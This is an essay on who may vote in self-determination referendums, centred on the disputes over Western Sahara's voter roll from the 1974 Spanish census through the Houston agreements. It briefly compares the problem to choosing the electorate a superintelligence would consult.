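# Who may vote in a self-determination referendum: Western Sahara, Schleswig, New Caledonia, Bougainville, and the electorate a superintelligence would consult

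## Why the voters must be chosen before the vote

In a self-determination referendum, the people of a territory choose whether to become independent, stay with the state that governs them, or join another state. In 1920 the usual word was plebiscite. Sarah Wambaugh, who founded the study of such votes, began her list with Avignon's 1791 vote on joining France; later scholars start with Massachusetts in 1776. The votes cluster around the unification of Italy, the peace treaties after the First World War, decolonisation, and the collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. *Independence referendums in international law*, by the lawyers Moeckli and Reimann, cites a dataset of 602 votes on sovereignty up to 2012, more than 100 of them on independence, and a narrower count of 63 independence referendums since 1860. Its own definition covers only votes on creating a new state, which excludes Schleswig,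 where voters chose between Denmark and Germany in 1920, but the problem of deciding who may vote is the same in both kinds of referendum.

In an ordinary election, the state already has an electorate, meaning everyone who may vote under the rules. Officials keep a roll, the written list of people they admit to vote, and anyone who dislikes the result can vote again in a few years. Eligibility depends mostly on citizenship, even for people who have moved away. According to the ACE Project, an online reference on running elections, almost every country that accepts votes from abroad accepts them only from its citizens.

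When a self-determination referendum decides which state the voters belong to, citizenship does not settle who may vote. The new state has no citizens yet, and citizenship of the old state is too broad because people outside the territory also hold it.

Organisers could give the vote to everyone who would become a citizen if independence won, but someone would first have to decide who those citizens would be. In Scotland's 2014 referendum, the voters and the future citizens did not fully match. The Scottish government planned to make Scottish-born people living elsewhere citizens on the first day of independence. A Scottish-born graduate who had left Edinburgh for a job in Amsterdam in 2012 would therefore have become a citizen but had no vote, while a citizen of another EU country living in Edinburgh had one. Ruvi Ziegler gives this example in *Independence Referendums*, a collection edited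 by Ziegler, Shaw and Bauböck (2014). He thinks the two groups should match as far as possible, but concedes that a state which does not exist yet would then have to settle its citizenship before the vote. New states have chosen their first citizens in quite different ways. Some gave citizenship to all permanent residents on the day of independence, some revived the citizenship of an earlier state, and others turned a provincial citizenship into a national one.

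Political theorists call this the boundary problem: a group cannot choose its own members by vote, because someone must first decide who may take part. A preliminary vote on membership would need its own list of voters. The best-known statement of the problem is in *The Approach to Self-Government* (1956) by the British lawyer Ivor Jennings, in a passage that *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement* (Whelan 1994) uses as its epigraph. Jennings was mocking President Woodrow Wilson's doctrine of self-determination when he wrote that letting the people decide sounded reasonable but was ridiculous "because the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." "Ridiculous" is too strong, because although the first list must come from something other than a vote of the people on it, such as a treaty, a statute or a bargain between the parties, one can still ask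 whether its makers chose well.

Someone must also choose the territory before choosing the voters. Wilson's Secretary of State, Robert Lansing, wondered whether the president meant "a race, a territorial area, or a community" when he spoke of self-determination. The choice mattered greatly in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the Serbs voted to remain in a common Yugoslav state. The Badinter Commission, a panel of jurists advising on the break-up of Yugoslavia, denied that they had a right to form their own state and suggested a referendum of all the republic's citizens. A majority in that referendum voted for independence, and many states recognised the result.

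Whelan finds the same arbitrariness in the settlement after the First World War. In Schleswig the peacemakers had the province vote in small units and then divided it, so that Danes and Germans both counted as peoples. In Czechoslovakia they kept the state whole, and the Germans of the border districts became a minority. Which territory should vote is still an open question for Northern Ireland. The Open University's *Who should get to vote on secession?* asks whether a vote on joining the Irish Republic should belong to the province alone or to all the voters of the United Kingdom and Ireland. In Western Sahara, New Caledonia and Bougainville, the territory was largely a given, and the hard part was deciding which people could vote.

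The United Nations left open who may vote when it set out its principles for colonies. On 14 December 1960 the General Assembly adopted resolution 1514, the *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, which declares that all peoples may freely determine their political status. The vote was 89 to none, with nine abstentions. A day later the Assembly adopted resolution 1541, *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation* (1960), which lists independence, free association with a state and integration into one as the possible outcomes. Association requires an informed and democratic choice, and integration requires universal adult suffrage as well. Neither resolution gives a rule for the roll, so universal suffrage could cover everyone who lives in a territory or everyone born there.

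The vote itself has gained legal weight. Moeckli and Reimann conclude, tentatively, that a secession is now lawful only if a referendum has approved it, apart from rare cases where nobody doubts what the people want. Other lawyers disagree. If Moeckli and Reimann are right, a flaw in the voter roll could weaken the new state's legal claim to independence, so a government that wants to contest the outcome has good reason to examine the roll first.

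### The usual criteria and the cut-off date

An eligibility criterion is a condition that gives a right to vote. The organisers of these referendums have drawn on six, usually in combination:

- Birth in the territory. This is simple to state, but it leaves out a woman who arrived at the age of two and admits a man whose parents were passing through.
- Descent from someone with a tie to the territory, usually a parent or grandparent. The organisers must say how many generations back the tie may lie.
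- Residence, either on a particular day or for a minimum period.
- Membership of a group, such as a tribe, a clan or an indigenous people. Here somebody has to vouch for the member, and somebody has to decide who may vouch.
- Citizenship, normally of the existing state. It tends to serve as an extra condition on top of another tie, for the reason given above.
- An entry in an earlier census or roll, the applicant's own or a relative's. Officials get a ready-made list this way, along with every mistake and omission of the people who compiled it.

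Claims to a vote rest mostly on birth and residence. According to Moeckli and Reimann, hardly anyone disputes the claim of residents who were born in the territory. The disputes concern natives who live elsewhere, residents who came from elsewhere, and people who were neither born in the territory nor live there but claim a tie through family or group. A non-resident voter is someone who lives outside the territory and may vote because of such a tie. Recent independence referendums have relied mainly on residence, which favours the people who will have to live with the result and excludes exiles.

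Most criteria need a cut-off date, the date by which a person must have been born, counted or resident to qualify. Without one, either side could move supporters in after the vote is announced. But an earlier date excludes more people who have since made their lives in the territory, and the date is rarely chosen impartially when everyone can see whom it would exclude.

International bodies have set loose limits on who may vote. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts birth and residence as reasonable evidence of a tie to the territory, provided the required period of residence is not excessive. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends requiring no more than six months, and it criticised Montenegro for requiring 24 months in its 2006 referendum. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Committee's test allows many different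 electoral rolls.

### One territory, three rolls

An invented territory can show how much the choice of voters can matter. It has 100 adult residents, all citizens of the state that governs it. Those born there have never lived anywhere else. Everybody has made up their mind, and everybody with a vote will use it.

| Group | Adults | For independence | For staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the territory | 40 | 28 | 12 |
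| Moved there more than ten years ago | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Moved there within the last ten years | 30 | 6 | 24 |

If every adult resident votes, independence loses by 54 to 46. If the organisers require ten years of residence, 70 people vote and independence wins by 40 to 30. If they require birth in the territory, 40 people vote and independence wins by 28 to 12. Each of these rules is defensible. The second and third create what lawyers call a restricted electorate, which excludes some adult citizens living in the territory.

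The choice of cut-off date can also change the result, and less visibly. Suppose everyone's preferences stay fixed, the organisers keep a residence rule and argue only about the date, and the recent arrivals of every year split in the same proportions. If the date admits 15 of the 30 recent arrivals, independence wins by 43 to 42. If a slightly later date admits 20 of them, the status quo wins by 46 to 44. If the organisers instead keep all 100 residents on the roll and add ten exiles who were born there and all want independence, independence wins by 56 to 54.

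The numbers in this example were chosen so that the roll would change the winner. That can happen only if the groups lean in different directions and the overall result is fairly close. If nine in ten of every group want the same thing, all of these lists produce the same winner, and a dispute about them can affect only the margin and the perceived legitimacy of the result. But the parties have to agree on the roll before anyone has voted, so they rely on guesses about how each group leans. A side that believes the newcomers' votes will make it lose has reason to oppose including them, even if it is wrong.

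### The rule, the proof and the appeal

Disputes about an electoral roll arise at three stages. The first is setting the rule, which means deciding which criteria to use, how to combine them, and what cut-off date to apply. The invented territory illustrates this stage, where most of the political argument happens.

An official then has to decide whether each person meets the rule. A man of sixty, whose birth nobody registered, might say that he was born in the territory to a family that moved about with its animals. The official must decide whether to accept a relative's sworn statement or an elder's word, and what to do if two elders contradict each other. Even if both parties sincerely accepted the words "born in the territory", who can vote may still depend on whose testimony counts. A strict standard of proof excludes people who qualify, especially the poor and those without papers,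 while a lax one admits people who don't. Since these errors may affect one side's supporters more, the standard of proof can change the result, just as the rule can.

The last stage is the appeal. Moeckli and Reimann point out that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds 173 states, guarantees voters an effective way to appeal in disputes about suffrage. The Covenant doesn't specify who hears the appeals, what new evidence an applicant may bring, whether one person may object to another's inclusion, or when the process ends, so someone has to decide. Each appeal means examining the applicant's evidence again, so a large number of them can amount to repeating the whole exercise, and a party that expects to lose the vote has little reason to hurry.

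Parties can agree to hold a vote and still not get through these stages. In Western Sahara, both parties accepted a referendum and then could not agree on who would vote in it. Moeckli and Reimann remark that referendums based on treaties are normally quite uncontroversial, because the main actors have already agreed on how to decide. That seems right for many such referendums, but Western Sahara is a clear exception.

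### Four territories and a wider electorate

Morocco claims Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, and the Polisario Front seeks its independence. The United Nations planned a referendum there in 1991 but never held it. In Schleswig, on the border between Denmark and Germany, people born in the voting area could vote in 1920 even if they had moved away. France held three independence votes in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, between 2018 and 2021 and excluded recent arrivals. In Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea, residents and people elsewhere with ties to the region voted in 2019.

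Artificial intelligence raises the same question on a larger scale. Under some proposals, a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, would leave the largest decisions to humanity. It would need a consulted electorate, the set of people or other beings whose choices it counts. There is no world citizenship to define that electorate, and humanity cannot vote on the matter first, for Jennings's reason. A rule of "every living adult" would exclude a fifteen-year-old girl who will probably live with the decision for longer than most voters. Proving eligibility would be harder than in any single territory because so many people have no identity papers. Anyone the system left out would need a body to appeal to, and that body would need the power to make the system change its list.

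## Western Sahara, 1974–1994: a colonial census and five ways to qualify

Western Sahara is a desert territory on the Atlantic coast of North Africa, somewhat larger than the United Kingdom, bordering Morocco, Algeria and Mauritania. Its native people, the Sahrawis (UN documents call them Saharans or Western Saharans), were traditionally nomads who lived in tribes under sheikhs. At different times, some sheikhs owed allegiance to the Moroccan sultan or had ties to Mauritania. Spain declared a protectorate in 1884. Manby's *Nationality and Statelessness Among Persons of Western Saharan Origin* (2020) reports that Spain absorbed the territory in 1958 and told the United Nations that it had no colonies in Africa, only provinces.

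The United Nations did not accept this, and from 1966 it called on Spain to arrange a referendum. For years Spain did nothing. In May 1973 a group of Sahrawis founded the Polisario Front to fight for independence. In 1974 Spain agreed to hold the vote the following year, and Spanish officials took a census to prepare for it.

King Hassan II of Morocco announced that he would not accept a referendum with independence on the ballot, because in his view the territory had always been Moroccan. Mauritania claimed it too. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion. In October 1975 the judges found that some tribes had owed allegiance to the sultan, but they found no tie of territorial sovereignty and nothing that would override the people's right to self-determination. According to *Keeping It Secret* (1995), a Human Rights Watch report, Hassan still took the opinion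 as support for his claim. Moroccan troops crossed the border, and some 350,000 Moroccan civilians followed in what is known as the Green March. In November Spain secretly agreed to hand the administration to Morocco and Mauritania, and Spain had left by the end of February 1976.

Polisario then proclaimed an independent state, the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic, and with Algerian support fought both Morocco and Mauritania. Mauritania made peace in 1979, and Morocco occupied most of the territory Mauritania gave up. During the 1980s the Moroccan army built a mined sand wall about 2,700 kilometres long, with all the main towns and the phosphate deposits on the Moroccan side. Polisario kept a strip of desert along the eastern and southern borders.

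Manby writes that about half of the native population fled, mostly to camps near Tindouf, a town in south-western Algeria. Polisario runs these camps with Algeria's permission.

### The 1974 census

The Spanish enumerators counted 73,497 Sahrawis, according to Human Rights Watch. They counted the people who were in the territory at the time and recorded their names, so the United Nations could later use the census as the start of a voter roll.

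That is an ordinary way to take a census of a settled population, but here it missed herders who were grazing their animals across a border or were in parts of the desert that no enumerator reached. It also missed Sahrawis who had moved away for good, including some who went north into Morocco after Spanish and French troops put down an uprising in 1958. The enumerators had no particular reason to look for either group.

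No one knows how many people the census missed, but the refugee figures give a reason to doubt its total. Manby puts the number of refugees at 40,000 by the middle of 1976, a little over half of the Spanish count, which fits the claim that half the population fled. The figure for the end of 1977 is 80,000, more than all the Sahrawis the Spanish had counted three years earlier, even though part of the population had stayed behind. Either the census missed a great many people, or Sahrawis from outside the territory joined the camps, or someone inflated the number of refugees. Polisario could not comfortably accept any of these explanations. The first undermines the census, which Polisario defended as the basis of the roll, and the second means that some people in its camps did not belong on the Spanish list.

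The census still had a great advantage in that Spain took it before the refugees left and Moroccan settlers arrived, so neither the war nor the settlement had affected it.

### The plan both sides accepted

The Organisation of African Unity was the first to propose a ceasefire and a referendum, but Morocco left the organisation in 1984 over the admission of Polisario's republic, and the United Nations took the lead. On 11 August 1988 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, and an envoy of the African organisation gave Morocco and Polisario a set of proposals. Both accepted them in principle on 30 August, in separate meetings and with comments. The full text of the proposals appeared in the United Nations report *The Situation Concerning Western Sahara* (1990).

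Voters would choose between independence and integration with Morocco, with no third option such as free association with another state. Each person whose eligibility was disputed was therefore a potential vote for one side or the other.

All Saharans whom the Spanish had counted in 1974, and who were now at least 18, would have the right to vote. An Identification Commission, made up of a population expert and three to five specialists in the demography of nomadic countries, would review the census and update it for births, deaths and population movements. The tribal chiefs would comment on its work.

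This rule suited the date the United Nations later set for the vote, January 1992. By then, nearly everyone on the 1974 Spanish list who was still alive would have turned 18, and nobody born after the census would have. With the dead removed, the list would therefore have covered the adults of 1992. Each year of delay after that would add new adults who were not on it.

The same 1990 report contained the *Implementation plan proposed by the Secretary-General pursuant to Security Council resolution 621*, drawn up after talks with the parties. In the plan, the census rule is the "agreed position of the parties", and it covers people inside the territory and outside it, whether as refugees or for other reasons. Officials would publish the lists as they went and let people challenge names. The commission would finish within 18 weeks of the ceasefire, and the vote would follow six weeks later.

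In a further report of 19 April 1991, Pérez de Cuéllar instructed the commission to update the census by removing the dead and considering applications from people who claimed a vote on the grounds that they were Western Saharans whom the census had omitted. The United Nations report *Question of Western Sahara* (1999) quotes this instruction, from paragraph 20. Ten days later the Security Council approved the 1991 report in *Resolution 690 (1991)* and set up the United Nations Mission for the Referendum in Western Sahara (MINURSO).

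Much of the later dispute was about the meaning of "omitted". The census certainly omitted a man who was in the territory in 1974 but out with his camels on the day the enumerators came. It is less clear whether it also omitted a man who had moved to Morocco sixteen years earlier, since it was meant to count only people present in the territory. The instruction also did not define "Western Saharan".

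### Forty thousand people on the move

The ceasefire took effect on 6 September 1991. The transitional period, during which the United Nations was to take charge of everything concerning the referendum, was supposed to begin the same day. It did not, because one party would not agree to it while large differences remained, according to MINURSO's *History*. The United Nations therefore had observers watching the ceasefire but little power over anything else in the territory.

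In 1991 Morocco moved about 40,000 people into the territory, more than half the number in the Spanish count. They lived under 24-hour guard in what Human Rights Watch calls "tent cities", and the Moroccan government gave them food and other benefits. Police and secret agents tightly restricted access to them.

Morocco said they were Sahrawis. Some of them may well have been, since Sahrawi families did live in southern Morocco. A sheikh on the Polisario side later told Human Rights Watch about members of his own tribe who had lived there. But the camps were closed to outsiders, so no independent observer could find out how many of the 40,000 were Sahrawis.

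Even if all of them did, Morocco had broken the agreed order of events. The implementation plan allowed Western Saharans living outside the territory to return only after the commission had found them eligible to vote. Human Rights Watch concluded that the transfer violated the settlement plan, and criticised both MINURSO and the Security Council for doing nothing to stop it.

Moving people into the territory in 1991 did not in itself give them a vote, because the voter list was based on the 1974 census. But the transfer could still affect the result if the United Nations accepted enough of them as Saharans "omitted" from the census, and three months after the ceasefire it widened the eligibility rules.

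### Five criteria

Pérez de Cuéllar issued the new rules on 19 December 1991, twelve days before he left office. An applicant had to meet only one of the five criteria. The descriptions below paraphrase the list printed by Human Rights Watch, and each includes an invented applicant who meets only that criterion.

1. **The applicant's name is on the revised 1974 census list.** Ahmed was born in Mauritania to Saharan parents who were also born there. He moved to Laayoune, the territory's main town, in 1972, alone and unmarried, and a Spanish enumerator wrote down his name.
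2. **The applicant was living in the territory in 1974 as a member of a Saharan tribe, but the Spanish could not count him or her.** Ahmed's cousin Brahim, with the same background, came with him in 1972. He was in the desert with a herd when the enumerators called.
3. **The applicant belongs to the immediate family of someone in either of those groups.** Brahim's daughter Fatma was born in a camp at Tindouf in 1976. She turned 18 in 1994.
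4. **The applicant's father was a Saharan born in the territory.** Salem was born in southern Morocco in 1960 and has never lived anywhere else. His father was born near Smara, in the north of Western Sahara, and left as a young man.
5. **The applicant belongs to a Saharan tribe of the territory and lived there before 1 December 1974, either for six years in a row or for twelve years with interruptions.** Mohamed comes from a family of southern Morocco. He kept a shop in Laayoune from 1960 to 1967 and then went home.

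Some of the details are odd. Salem qualifies through his father, but a man whose mother came from Smara and whose father came from southern Morocco does not, unless he meets another criterion. Birth in the territory does not by itself give anyone a vote. The wording also leaves unclear how to count the twelve interrupted years. A herder who spent four months of every year in the territory might need twelve such years or thirty-six.

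No criterion on the list refers to residence in 1991, so a Moroccan family that settled in Laayoune in 1977, with no Saharan ancestry, had no route to a vote. Both parties had accepted the exclusion of such settlers and were quarrelling over which Sahrawis qualified. This was an extremely restricted electorate, and it became more so with every year that settlers kept coming. By 2019, according to Manby, people from Morocco proper outnumbered the descendants of the Sahrawis who had stayed by four to one.

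### Why the father and the earlier residence mattered most

The first three criteria depend on who was in the territory in 1974. They allow for mistakes by the enumerators and for children, so they produce a larger electorate than the Spanish list, but one still tied to a population of roughly known size.

The other two criteria did not require that tie. Salem and Mohamed were both in Morocco when the census was taken, and Salem could qualify without ever having seen the territory. If a man born near Smara in 1920 moved north and raised six children there, all six had a vote. Nobody knew how many such men there had been. The Spanish count was 73,497, but Morocco later submitted 180,000 applications, including 100,000 for people who lived outside the territory. Most of those people still had to prove their claims, but the number gives an idea of how far the new rules seemed to widen the electorate.

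Eligibility was also harder to prove for people whose names an official could not look up on the Spanish list. Unless the family had kept some Spanish document, the only evidence of where a nomad's father was born in 1920, or where a shopkeeper was living in 1963, was usually an old man's memory. Morocco maintained that oral testimony alone should be enough under any of the five criteria. Polisario objected that memory is limited and that the parties could pressure the tribal leaders who would testify.

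Both parties also seem to have guessed that these people would vote for integration with Morocco. Polisario had good reason to assume so, since they lived under the Moroccan government, many had done so for decades, and Morocco wanted them on the roll. But no one had asked them, and a family that left because of a Spanish army did not necessarily like a Moroccan one.

### Two readings of one list

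Morocco accepted the five criteria at once, although it found some needlessly restrictive. It had wanted, for example, to include the great-grandchildren of people born in the territory. Polisario rejected the criteria because they would expand the electorate too far beyond the census. The United Nations report *Question of Western Sahara* (1992) records both responses and the Secretary-General's admission that the vote due in January 1992 had not taken place.

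Polisario's case began with the 1988 text, in which both parties had accepted that the Saharans counted in 1974 would vote. The United Nations itself had described this as their agreed position. Polisario argued that updating the census meant removing the dead and adding children and people the enumerators had missed. On this reading, the commission could correct omissions one at a time, as exceptions. The Secretary-General had no business creating new classes of voters three months into a ceasefire that Polisario had accepted on the basis of the 1974 list.

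Morocco argued that the census had missed people who were entitled to vote. As Manby sums up its position, it sought to include all the Saharan tribes with links to the former colony. On this argument, if the referendum belonged to the people of Western Sahara, a Sahrawi the Spanish census had missed had the same right to vote as one it had counted. Nomads had never organised their lives around the borders that Spain and France drew. By the same reasoning, a family that Spanish troops had driven out before 1974 should not lose its vote when a family that fled Moroccan troops in 1976 kept its own. Morocco could also point to the instruction of April 1991, which the Security Council had approved and which told the commission to consider Saharans the census had omitted.

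The two readings conflicted most directly over the words "a Saharan tribe belonging to the territory". Tribes were divided into fractions and subfractions, and many had members on both sides of the border. Human Rights Watch reports that Polisario argued that a subfraction belonged to the territory only if the Spanish had counted most of its members there. Otherwise, it said, outsiders would decide the future of the true inhabitants, as if Kenyan Maasai could vote in a Tanzanian election because Maasai also live in Tanzania. Morocco wanted to admit each subfraction as a whole, however few of its members had lived inside the colonial border, and to add others that the border had unfairly cut off.

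If the Spanish had counted only 40 of a subfraction's 600 adults, the other 560 could not use their membership as a ground for voting under Polisario's reading. Under Morocco's reading, all 600 would belong to a tribe of the territory, and those who could also show the required years of residence could vote. Disputes over three such groupings later held up the whole process.

The text favors Polisario's position on the starting point. The 1988 plan rested on the census, and it is hard to see how "updating" a list of people present in 1974 could bring in Salem, who had never been there. Morocco had the stronger case on individuals the census had missed, since the United Nations had promised, before the ceasefire and before either side knew the criteria, to hear such claims. Neither text settles the case of the exile who left before 1974. The fairness argument for including him is strong, but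 Morocco weakened it by moving 40,000 people across the border before anyone had checked them.

Human Rights Watch thought that the aim of including overlooked Sahrawis may have been proper, but that changing the rules unilaterally was a bad sign for the plan. The Security Council supported these rules less strongly than it had supported the plan in April, when it approved the Secretary-General's report outright. In *Resolution 725 (1991)*, adopted on 31 December, it approved his efforts to organise the referendum but only "welcomed" the report that contained the criteria.

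### The compromise of 1993 and 1994

A new special representative, the former Pakistani foreign minister Sahabzada Yaqub-Khan, spent the summer of 1992 talking to both parties. He began with the rights the losing side would keep after the referendum, an easier subject than the voter roll, hoping to build some trust. The talks produced no agreement on these safeguards, but Polisario, while still objecting to the eligibility criteria, agreed to help look for an interpretation that both sides could share.

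From then on the five criteria were fixed, and negotiations concerned only their meaning and the proof they required. In March 1993 Yaqub-Khan took the outline of a compromise to the region. Morocco did not object to its main elements. Polisario did not reject it outright but kept its reservations about testimony, as the new Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, wrote in his *Report of the Secretary-General on the Situation Concerning Western Sahara* (1993). Boutros-Ghali decided to visit the region in June to press for an agreement. The United Nations planned to start registering voters that month, beginning with the updated Spanish lists, which neither side disputed. Both parties agreed that tribal chiefs and observers from each side would take part. Boutros-Ghali still hoped to finish preparing for the referendum by the end of the year.

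That timetable slipped too. In resolution 907 of 29 March 1994, the Security Council told the Identification Commission to go ahead on the basis of the Secretary-General's compromise while the United Nations kept trying to win both parties' cooperation. In effect, the Council had decided to start applying the rules before the parties fully agreed on what they meant. This was defensible, because two years of talks about definitions had not produced a single registered voter. But any disagreement left in the text would come up again in the interview of every applicant it affected.

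The commission began interviewing applicants on 28 August 1994, more than two and a half years after the date first set for the vote.

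## Western Sahara, 1994–2000: interviews, contested groups and appeals

The Identification Commission had to interview every applicant in person, and there were far more applicants than the Security Council had been led to expect. Morocco had submitted about 180,000 applications and Polisario about 40,000, according to Human Rights Watch, and another 14,500 people had applied in Mauritania. Some 120,000 of Morocco's applications arrived just before the deadline of 25 October 1994. A diplomat told Human Rights Watch that earlier UN reports had assumed about 125,000 applications in all, so a Security Council mission that visited the region in June 1995 discovered roughly 100,000 more.

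### One applicant's path

Hamdi, an invented applicant, lives in Laayoune in 1995. He was in southern Morocco when the Spanish took their census, so he is not listed in it, and he has no Spanish papers. But he says his father was a Saharan born in the territory, which would qualify him under the fourth of the five criteria.

Hamdi first had to get a form from the Moroccan authorities. The United Nations had given the forms to the two parties, Morocco and Polisario, which handed them out, helped people fill them in and sent them back. MINURSO did this itself only in Mauritania. The UN's internal oversight office explained that applicants needed help with the form and that MINURSO would have needed a vast staff to provide it. But an official who suspected Hamdi of favouring independence could refuse to give him a form, and the United Nations would never hear of him. Polisario had the same power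 over people in its camps. A member of the commission told Human Rights Watch, "There is no way of knowing who may have been excluded."

Anyone the parties had passed over could still apply directly to MINURSO. In Laayoune, however, Moroccan police and secret agents stood outside the UN buildings, and every staff member Human Rights Watch asked said the police and agents routinely turned such applicants away, though one added that some now got in. Governor Mohammed Azmi, the Moroccan official who dealt with MINURSO, denied that anyone restricted access. He apologised for the guards who had just stopped the organisation's researcher, but guards stopped her again the next day.

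On the day of his interview, Hamdi cannot make his own way to the centre. Moroccan officials gather the applicants at a meeting point and drive them there in vans. Two senior UN officials confirmed this practice, and one said that what happened outside the UN compound was "not our business."

At the centre, Hamdi sits before a UN commissioner and a registration officer, who go through his form and ask for documents. Two sheikhs of his tribal subfraction, one living in the Moroccan-held territory and the other in the Algerian camps, then question him. The tribes had elected their sheikhs in 1973, before either party ruled them, and where a sheikh had died the parties agreed on a substitute. Each sheikh states under oath whether Hamdi is who he says he is and whether he belongs to a valid subfraction. Two observers from each party and one from the Organisation of African Unity watch in silence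 and must submit any objection in writing within 48 hours. The interview usually takes a few minutes. To hold these interviews, the United Nations flew sheikhs and observers across the front line every week, to four centres in the Moroccan-held territory and four in the camps.

If the sheikhs disagree about Hamdi, he must offer "convincing evidence" of his own. Erik Jensen, the head of the mission, had set this rule for applicants with no census entry, no documents and two sheikhs who contradicted each other, but nobody had published a definition of "convincing evidence". Jensen told Human Rights Watch that he had meant a narrow set of cases, in which the applicant could not prove his parentage but a brother or sister already had.

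Under this rule, either sheikh could normally block an applicant without papers but could not get one accepted alone. Each party therefore had a reason to want its sheikhs to reject the other side's applicants, regardless of what the sheikhs remembered. The sheikhs from the camps told the Security Council mission that they had disagreed with their counterparts in 75% of cases. If that is even roughly right, how disagreements were handled affected the roll more than the wording of the criteria did.

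Hamdi leaves with a receipt but no decision. A legal committee at MINURSO will review his file. The mission planned to announce no results until it had interviewed everyone, and to give no reasons to the people it refused. Withholding the results had some justification, because a party that saw it was losing the contest over the roll could have stopped cooperating. But the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking whether commissioners in different centres applied the same standard.

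Hamdi will later need the receipt to collect a voter's card. Frank Ruddy, an American and former deputy chairman of the commission, testified to the US Congress in January 1995 that Moroccan officials took receipts from people in the vans on the way back. Other staff members heard the same from applicants' relatives. The UN oversight office replied that MINURSO kept every applicant's photograph and fingerprints. This largely addresses the fear that someone else would use Hamdi's receipt, but it helps Hamdi less, because he would have to go past the same police to report that they had taken it.

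### What the 1995 investigation could establish

Most of this description comes from a Human Rights Watch mission to Laayoune and the Tindouf camps in August 1995. Its researcher interviewed UN staff, sheikhs, Moroccan and Polisario officials, and diplomats in New York. Nearly all the UN staff spoke anonymously. MINURSO allowed her half an hour in the Laayoune identification centre, and agents followed her so closely that she could not get first-hand accounts from Sahrawis living under Moroccan control. The sheikhs she quotes all lived in the camps. Her evidence about procedure is strong, and senior officials confirmed much of it, but her evidence about the honesty of particular applicants is weaker.

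One sheikh described a session in Smara with 3,000 applicants, of whom only 107 were in the Spanish census. He said that he recognised none of them, and that the sheikh from the Moroccan side recognised them all but later apologised to him, explaining that he feared for his family. Another sheikh said that only nine of 813 applicants in Boujdour came from his tribe. Abderrahman Laibek, a Moroccan observer, said that the Moroccan-side sheikh in Smara recognised the applicants because he lived among them, whereas the other sheikh had not seen them for twenty years and automatically refused anyone missing from the census.

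Laibek had a point about the twenty years, since a sheikh who left in 1975 could hardly recognise a man who had been a child then or had grown up in Morocco. But several UN staff members, who had no tribal loyalties, also reported that some applicants from the Moroccan side seemed to have memorised their answers and did not understand how the tribes were organised. A former staff member saw Moroccan observers shout at sheikhs during breaks for "deciding the wrong way", and noticed that these sheikhs were sometimes missing the next day.

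The most serious allegations were against the United Nations. A former commission member said that before a session with applicants from around Marrakesh, the head of the centre told the team to be ready to resign if they marked any of them "uncertain" or "fail". Another said that a superior forbade him to ask supplementary questions. Each allegation rests on the account of one unnamed person, but the two accounts describe similar pressure.

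The UN's published replies mostly answered Ruddy, whose testimony had led its oversight office to investigate. The office found inefficiency and waste but no mismanagement, and did not examine whether Morocco had obstructed the process or whether identification was fair. It said Ruddy's contract had ended because of his performance and his inability to work with the Moroccans, so he had a grievance, though others supported much of his account. The office also pointed out that people kept away from the centres could still apply after the deadline. Jensen told Human Rights Watch in October 1995 that receipts were no longer being confiscated. A sheikh from the camps said that one abuse had ended, as Moroccans no longer filmed and intimidated people in the waiting rooms.

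Human Rights Watch found that both parties obstructed voter identification but blamed Morocco far more, which fits most of what its witnesses described. Polisario also delayed the process by withdrawing for about a month in the summer of 1995, after a Moroccan military court gave eight young demonstrators sentences of fifteen to twenty years. Azmi complained, too, that Polisario sheikhs failed to appear.

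The 1996 article by MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, reached much the same verdict, but it adds little independent support because it relied on interviews from the same visit. According to the article, the commission had identified 49,808 of more than 230,000 applicants by mid-August 1995, after almost a year. At that pace it would have needed about three and a half more years to finish, whereas the original plan had allowed 18 weeks for the whole job.

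### Three groupings and the suspension of 1996

Identification then almost stopped, mainly because of three tribal groupings that the United Nations coded H41, H61 and J51/52. Human Rights Watch calls them "Chorfa", "Tribes of the North" and "Coastal and Southern" tribes. These look more like census headings than tribal names, and a commissioner remarked that Chorfa, which some applicants gave as their tribe, was not a tribe.

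The Secretary-General reported in September 1995 that few members of these groupings had been in the territory at the time of the census. Members also made up about half of the 100,000 applicants living in southern Morocco, which made the groupings the hardest case in the earlier dispute over which subfractions belonged to the territory. Hardly any of them could use their membership to claim a vote on Polisario's reading, while Morocco's would let tens of thousands at least try to prove the rest of their claim.

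On 8 May 1996 Boutros-Ghali reported that every attempt to restart the commission's work had failed because of the parties' positions. The commission had by then identified 60,000 people, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1996). Morocco's ambassador, Snoussi (1996), reminded the Security Council in a letter that Boutros-Ghali had traced the basic obstacle to certain tribal groups and to people living outside the territory. Since Polisario objected to both, the letter was in effect blaming Polisario.

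In resolution 1056 of 29 May 1996, the UN Security Council suspended voter identification until both parties gave "concrete and convincing evidence" that they would complete it without further obstacles. The meeting lasted four minutes (United Nations, 1996). Most of the civilian staff left, and the commission's records went into storage in Geneva.

### The Houston agreements

In 1997 the new Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, appointed James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, as his envoy. Baker found that both parties would discuss only the existing plan, and he brought them together for direct talks in Lisbon, London and finally Houston. He told them that no point would be final until they had settled every point. The United Nations published the results in September 1997 as a set of short texts, known together as the Houston agreements.

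The parties promised not to "directly or indirectly sponsor or present for identification" anyone from the three contested groupings except people counted in the 1974 census and their immediate families. But they did not have to stop other members from coming on their own, and the commission would interview those who came. Applicants from all the other groupings could come forward freely. The agreements also required the commission to consider oral testimony, as Morocco had wanted, and to give both parties the results to date as totals, without names.

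This compromise cleverly avoided the question of who belonged. Polisario obtained a promise that Morocco would not bring in tens of thousands of people from the contested groupings, and Morocco did not have to concede that any of them lacked a right to vote. The compromise could work only if few of these people applied without a sponsor. The parties had not said how to establish whether an applicant had a sponsor, or what would happen if he had one.

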